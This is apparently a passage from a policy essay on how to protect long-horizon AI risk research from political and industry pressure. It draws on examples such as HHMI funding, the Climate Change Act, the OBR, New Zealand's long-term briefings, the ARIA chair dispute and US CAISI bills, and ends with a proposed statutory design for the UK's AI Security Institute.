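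A permanent endowment also releases money slowly, which is a serious drawback if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. The trustees could instead spend the capital over a decade. At a 4 per cent return, £300 million would provide about £37 million a year for ten years, three times as much as a permanent endowment. The fund would still cover a six-year project without renewals.

### Evidence from long grants

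The best-known evidence that secure funding changes research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private institute with a large endowment, had appointed about 70 of them as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people instead of specific projects, for five years at a time. Its first review is usually lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get time to wind down.

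The comparison group was about 400 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These grants typically lasted three to five years and tied scientists to planned results, and reviewers were less forgiving of failure at renewal. The researchers compared how each group's output changed, giving more weight to the NIH scientists who had most resembled the Hughes investigators before the investigators were appointed.

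The Hughes investigators published about 39 per cent more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and about 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also explored more new subjects. But they had more failures, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that received fewer citations than any of their earlier papers.

The institute did not choose its investigators at random, so it may have spotted promise that earlier publications did not show. It also gave them more money and prestige, and prestige alone can attract citations. The study therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from longer funding. Its subjects were also proven scientists in an established field, whereas a new alignment researcher has a shorter record, and citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. The results make it plausible that long funding encourages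 bolder work, but they do not show how large the effect would be at an AI risk body.

### Whether secure money protects weak projects

Critics can point to the extra failures under reserved funding. If nobody outside a project can cut it, its managers may let it continue long after it has stopped being useful. The seriousness of this problem depends on how well reviewers can tell good projects from weak ones.

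Suppose reviewers renew 95 per cent of good projects and 50 per cent of weak ones at each review. With five annual reviews, about 77 per cent of the good projects and only 3 per cent of the weak ones finish. With a single review, 95 per cent of the good projects and 50 per cent of the weak ones finish, so annual review is probably worth the loss of some good projects. If reviewers cannot tell good projects from weak ones and renew 85 per cent of both, annual review stops more than half of each kind, and a single review nearly doubles the number of good projects that finish. Testing work is closer to the first case, and early theoretical research is closer to the second.

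A body can also keep its total funding secure while stopping individual projects. ARIA's programme directors, who are specialists, can end a project and move its money elsewhere. In 2025–26 the agency introduced yearly evaluations of its programmes. It also redirected part of Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems, towards basic tools for future methods. This arrangement lets people who understand the research decide what to stop, but it works only if they are willing to abandon their own ideas. ARIA is too young for anyone to judge whether they do so often enough.

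### Private gifts and dependence on AI companies

AI companies are among the most likely donors to AI safety research, and they have an interest in what it finds. A similar conflict of interest arose in a $100 million NIH trial of moderate drinking, for which alcohol companies had agreed to pay most of the cost through NIH's foundation. NIH ended the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that its staff had courted the companies and framed the research in a way that favoured a finding of health benefits.

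AI companies already pay for part of the Alignment Project, but AISI tests their models with separate money, which limits the risk that donors will influence the tests. A company could still influence which topics researchers study, for instance by funding alignment theory but not research on how chatbots affect children. A public body could limit this by capping each donor's share, pooling the gifts and collecting several years' money in advance, so that no donor could threaten to withdraw funding after an unwelcome result.

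Refusing company money would not remove every source of influence, as the 2026 dispute over ARIA's chair showed. Officials learned on 31 July that Matt Clifford planned to join Anthropic, according to the science minister, McDonald (2026). In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company and did not use ARIA's information to help it. The public learned on 2 September of the job, which The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* describes as managing Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America.

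Anthropic maintained that the two roles would not conflict (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). But in a House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. Two days later, Clifford decided to resign. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. The department barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

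The dispute involved no gift, and no published evidence shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic in any ARIA decision. However, he held several influential posts. In January, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) also listed him as vice-chair of AISI's external advisory board and the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. ARIA has other links to the industry, including a board member from an Alphabet company and an unpaid partnership with Google DeepMind. Such links are hard to avoid because many people who understand advanced AI are employed by the companies that build it.

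ARIA's financial independence would not have resolved the conflict. Ministers had kept the power to appoint and remove the chair, and their officials had approved the arrangement, which ended only after the job became public and an MP objected.

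## Legal mandates and oversight that protect long-horizon work

ARIA had a growing budget, but ministers could still choose and remove its chair. Other protections, which political scientists call insulation, are rules that make it harder for the current government to close, defund or redirect a public body, whatever its budget.

### A founding statute

A founding statute protects a public body from ministers who want to redirect it by announcement. British ministers renamed AISI, dropped bias from its work and moved it to the Cabinet Office without a vote in Parliament. If a statute had listed bias among AISI's duties, Peter Kyle would have needed a bill to remove that duty, although he could still have left the work short of staff.

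The Climate Change Act 2008 sets out in detail the role of the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Almost every MP who voted on the Act supported it. After getting the committee's advice, ministers set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years before the period begins. If they choose a different limit from the one the committee recommends, they must publish their reasons.

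Governments led by both main parties set the first six limits at essentially the level the committee recommended, and the country met the first three. In 2011 ministers who disliked the limit for 2023 to 2027 won a promise to review it, but the government left it unchanged in 2014. British emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level. The Act accounts for only part of that fall, since cheap gas and European rules also helped to close coal power stations.

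The High Court has enforced the Act, ruling in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the Act's limits were unlawful. The Act contains numbers and dates, so a court can tell whether a minister has complied, whereas the Welsh duty to consider future generations proved too vague to enforce. A legal duty to "consider long-term AI risk" would probably be too vague as well.

The committee also survived the coalition's 2010 cull, which ended two environmental commissions that had no statutory basis. Its position is less secure now. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act, which would remove the committee's legal basis. She argued that the Act raised energy costs. Reform UK, a rival party on the right, also wants to abandon the country's net zero target. The statute has not preserved the political agreement of 2008, but its opponents have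 to campaign against it openly and then win a vote.

A founding statute can also preserve the wrong priorities. FedScoop noted that CAISI still has no formal authorisation from Congress. The bills that would provide it reflect the politics of 2026. Senator Young's office (2026) said the Senate version takes account of the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre. If that bill passed, a later president who wanted more research on loss of control would inherit a law written for other purposes.

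AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill, H.R. 9363. But the U.S. House text ends the centre's legal basis five years after enactment, while authorising funding until September 2032. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the legal basis would expire about eight months before the funding authorisation. Supporters would have to win a second vote to keep the centre's legal protection.

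### Choosing and removing the head

A director with four years left in a fixed term has less need to choose subjects that please a new minister. A cross-party board, or a cross-party vote on appointments, makes it harder for one party to install a loyalist when the term ends.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official economic forecasts, combines the two. The chancellor appoints its chair for five years, but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss one. These rules do not keep a chair in post after a serious mistake. Richard Hughes resigned in December 2025, days after the OBR accidentally released its Budget forecast early.

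The British government bypassed the OBR in September 2022 without changing its leadership. The chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, and the law did not require him to publish one for an announcement outside the normal Budget. Government borrowing costs rose sharply, and within weeks Kwarteng had lost his job and his successor had reversed most of the cuts. In 2024 Parliament changed the law to require an OBR assessment of any very large tax or spending plan. Financial markets had reacted to the tax cuts within days, but no market would react if a minister ignored a report on AI risks in 2040.

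The American proposals for CAISI offer much less protection. H.R. 9363 lets the commerce secretary appoint the director and sets no fixed term. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the same appointment method in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Either bill would make CAISI harder to close, but a new secretary could replace its director immediately.

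Ministers can also leave a post empty. The Climate Change Committee had only an interim chair for about two years after Lord Deben's term ended in 2023, and Israel's commission effectively ended when the Knesset did not replace its first commissioner. The members of a cross-party board may also agree most easily on uncontroversial subjects, so a board meant to protect difficult long-term work could steer a body away from it.

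### Long-range reports and the duty to reply

Regular reports to parliament can expose a gradual shift away from long-horizon work. No public document shows how AISI divides its staff between urgent and long-horizon work, so MPs could not tell if the long-horizon share fell. An annual breakdown would let them see any such fall and ask why. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to Congress on CAISI's budget, goals and metrics, but not on how much of its work is long-term.

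A legal requirement to publish a long-range report gives slow research more protection, because it gives that research something to deliver. A team with few countable results can still point to a chapter that its institution must publish by law.

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required the heads of government departments to publish, at least once every three years, a Long-term Insights Briefing on trends, risks and opportunities facing the country. They consulted the public on the subject and wrote the briefing independently of ministers, and MPs then examined it.

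By October 2025 departments had completed only one round of briefings, according to the broadcaster RNZ (2025), and a new coalition was already changing the law. RNZ reported that the coalition's bill freed 34 departments from the duty to write briefings and left a single one, to be written by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The bill also made department heads reapply for their jobs when their terms ended. The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) took effect on 3 June.

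Of the 94 people and organisations that commented on the bill, 68 opposed it and 5 supported it, according to the New Zealand Parliament (2025). Most of the comments concerned diversity rules, so these figures are weak evidence of opinion on the briefings. But some unlikely groups defended the briefings. The Public Service Association, a trade union, called the weaker emphasis on the long-term public interest "reckless". The Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objected to putting the prime minister's department in sole charge. Its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* proposed that departments in the same sector write joint briefings, which would have cut the number of reports without leaving them all to one department.

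One round is too little evidence to judge whether the briefings improved any policy, and 34 reports may well have been too many. The duty lasted less than six years. New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so a governing majority can change a law more easily than in most democracies. New Zealand First, a party in the coalition that cut back the briefings, had helped pass the original Act.

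A long-range report can also survive but have little effect. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) regularly projects the public finances 50 years ahead. In July 2025 it projected that government debt would reach about 270 per cent of national income by the early 2070s if policy did not change. It also found that the "triple lock", a generous rule for raising state pensions, would cost about three times as much by 2030 as first expected. The government restated its commitment to the policy. Chancellors focus far more on the OBR's five-year forecast, because it shows whether they are meeting their own fiscal targets.

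A duty to reply makes it harder for ministers to ignore a report. The British government must respond to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress report by 15 October each year. By convention, it has two months to reply to reports by parliamentary committees. Ministers can meet either requirement with a short, noncommittal reply. A stronger duty would make them accept each recommendation or give a reason for rejecting it, though they could still accept a recommendation and not act on it.

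### A research arm with its own staff

Urgent tests can take engineers away from slow research even if the law protects a public body's director and reports. The body could guard against this by giving its research arm a separate head and limiting how many researchers the testers may borrow.

Suppose an institute has 120 technical staff, of whom 30 do long-horizon research. It faces four month-long emergencies a year, and a researcher who helps with one needs another two weeks to pick up the interrupted work. The table shows the effect of letting testers borrow at most six researchers at a time.

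| | No limit | Limit of six |
|---|---|---|
| Research time lost each year | 50% | 10% |
| Staff available in an emergency | 120 | 96 |

The limit saves most of the research but leaves a fifth fewer people for the emergency. If AI agents had just broken into a hospital network, a director might rightly want all 120 people working on it. The limit therefore needs an exception, which a hostile minister could invoke every month. A minister could also change the research arm's instructions, as Gabbard did when she told IARPA to work on near-term problems.

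Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also worry that AISI will overstretch its technical staff. They want it to plan ambitious research with ARIA, for example on ways to trace what AI agents do, but not to become a research funder. This advice is in tension with the Alignment Project, a grant fund. Moving such grants to ARIA would put them under an agency that ministers cannot dissolve by regulation before 2032. But ARIA's researchers might then have less contact with AISI's testers, who see new models first.

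### "Guardrails for growth" and a separate regulator

The most detailed recent proposals for British AI law come from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, it listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards. These include a lack of powers to access models or halt a release, a lack of mandatory incident reporting and insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

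The committee suggested that the government might need to combine targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It wanted the government to explain how these would work together.

It also separated research from regulation. It stressed that AISI "is not a regulator" and depends on voluntary cooperation, and that decisions about acceptable risks must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. This separation implies that a body other than AISI should hold the new powers.

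A separate regulator would protect long-horizon work, because the complaints, deadlines and court cases that regulators have to deal with would probably take priority over research in a shared organisation. The EU's AI Office, which both studies and regulates models, had a small staff when it began enforcement with requests for information. Companies may also speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine them.

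H.R. 9363 would impose an extreme separation between CAISI's work and regulation. If a company gave CAISI information, American governments at every level could not use it to regulate the company's related activities, and CAISI could not publish it without the company's consent. Companies would have little reason to hide problems from CAISI, but a regulator could not act on a danger CAISI learned about this way.

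ControlAI, a British campaign group, argued in a policy brief that AISI itself should instead be the regulator, with the authority to enforce safety standards for advanced models. This would avoid splitting a small pool of experts between two organisations, and the regulator would understand the technology from the start. But enforcement work could crowd out AISI's research.

Others disagree about whether Britain needs a single regulator. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argued that one regulator for the underlying models could reduce the burden on businesses that use them. In a June speech recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a Conservative peer and former minister opposed a single AI regulator but praised AISI as something Britain was doing well. AISI might therefore lose some of its cross-party support if it became a regulator.

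Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on existing harms, such as sexualised deepfakes and unfair profiling of prisoners. These harms deserve a regulator, but they would bring it a steady flow of urgent cases, which is another reason not to house AISI's slower research there.

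None of the ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth* concerns long-horizon research, and the committee said it was dealing mainly with short- and medium-term measures. It did want AISI's access to talent "protected and strengthened". If the government adopted the other proposals without protecting research, AISI's experts would probably spend more of their time checking safety evidence and incident reports.

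### The government's response so far

By convention, the government should reply to *Guardrails for growth* by mid-January 2027. The government was already considering new powers before the committee reported. In January 2025 it accepted the need for AI legislation and promised AISI a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute cited press reports that a planned bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, outside its parent department's direct control, but the bill never became law. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

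The government went further in October and proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the addition would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This could close the gap in access, but the power would belong to ministers, and the addition would not insulate AISI.

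Burnham's four principles of 30 November came closest to an answer. Presenting them to MPs, he suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks. In the transcript published by Byrne, the committee chair welcomed the principles as similar to those in *Guardrails for growth*. He asked whether the companies would cooperate, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him they wanted governments to intervene.

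### The democratic objection

Insulating AI risk research from politics can take choices away from voters. Nobody knows which AI risks deserve the most attention, and the answer depends on values as well as expertise. Some voters may consider biased hiring software a greater wrong than a loss of control over AI that might never happen, and they are entitled to elect a government that agrees. A protected research arm could keep spending their taxes on an earlier parliament's priorities. Its staff would come from a small field with close ties to AI companies, and voters could not remove them if their judgement proved poor.

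New Zealand's government made a similar case for loosening its public service law. *Public Service Amendment Bill*, a Cabinet paper from the Office of the Minister for the Public Service, argued that a less prescriptive law would let each government set some objectives without legislation. When a law prescribes how every department must think about the future, departments can easily end up complying as a formality, and a new government should not need to pass a bill each time its objectives change.

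The objection is weaker against rules that make ministers explain themselves but leave the decision to them. The Climate Change Committee does not set emissions limits, and the OBR does not set taxes. Badenoch can ask voters to back repeal of the Climate Change Act, and if they agree, Parliament can repeal it. The objection is much stronger against a guaranteed share of staff or a list of protected subjects, because these could stop an elected government from moving money to something it promised voters.

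Supporters of insulation can reply that people too young to vote will bear many of the consequences. That is a good reason to make governments consider the long term, but it does not show that a particular group of researchers knows what those people would want.

### The irrelevance objection

A protected body may also lose the access to ministers that makes it useful. Burnham read parts of the AI Security Institute's letter to MPs the day after it reached him. Ministers tend to confide in advisers they trust and control, and may tell much less to a body whose director they cannot dismiss and whose reports might embarrass them. That body could then spend years on questions that no decision-maker is asking.

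AISI also depends on the support of foreign governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how, in September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. A British statute could not have settled a dispute with the US government, and an institute with weaker links to the prime minister might have had to wait longer.

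An independent body can stay in contact with ministers, as the OBR does. Its staff work with Treasury officials for weeks before each Budget because the chancellor needs their forecast. AISI's testers can also offer ministers something they want at short notice. Theorists working on systems that do not yet exist have much less to offer in the short term, so they need protection the most and would also be the easiest to ignore.

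The bill H.R. 9363 would give CAISI's director a place in White House discussions on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The president's advisers would still decide how seriously to take those assessments.

### A combined design

A British government could keep AISI's testers close to ministers and insulate only the slower research. For example, an Act of Parliament could provide that:

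- the prime minister continues to direct AISI's testing;
- a research arm chooses its own projects, within the broad purpose of reducing severe risks from future AI systems;
- the research head serves a single seven-year term, and ministers need a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the head;
- a deputy takes over automatically if the post falls vacant;
- testers may borrow at most a fifth of the researchers, and AISI tells Parliament about any exception;
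- the research arm reports every two years on dangers expected after the next general election, and ministers must reply within three months with reasons for anything they reject;
- a separate regulator holds the powers to demand access to models and halt their release.

The design has no cross-party board because the Commons committee already includes several parties. The researchers would stay in the same organisation as the testers, so they could learn from new models and reach ministers through colleagues whom ministers need. The research arm would also need multi-year funding.

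Under AISI's present arrangements, a new prime minister who took office in 2029 and considered the research a waste could end it that week with an announcement. Under the Act, the prime minister could redirect the testing at once but would need the committee's consent to remove the research head. The new governing party would probably have a majority on that committee, so the outcome would depend on whether its MPs were willing to refuse.

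The prime minister could instead pass a bill to abolish the research arm. With a Commons majority, this might take several months, or more than a year if the House of Lords resisted. A six-year project in its final year might finish in that time, but one in its second year would not. The prime minister could also cut the research arm's grant at the next spending review, which would need no new law and attract less attention.

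Problems would arise under friendly governments too. The regulator, the testers and the research arm would compete for the same few specialists, and ministers might let the regulator pay more because its work was urgent. A weak research head could stay for seven years if nobody outside the field could recognise poor work. The researchers might also come to treat the two-yearly report as their main product, and choose projects that would fill a chapter by the deadline.
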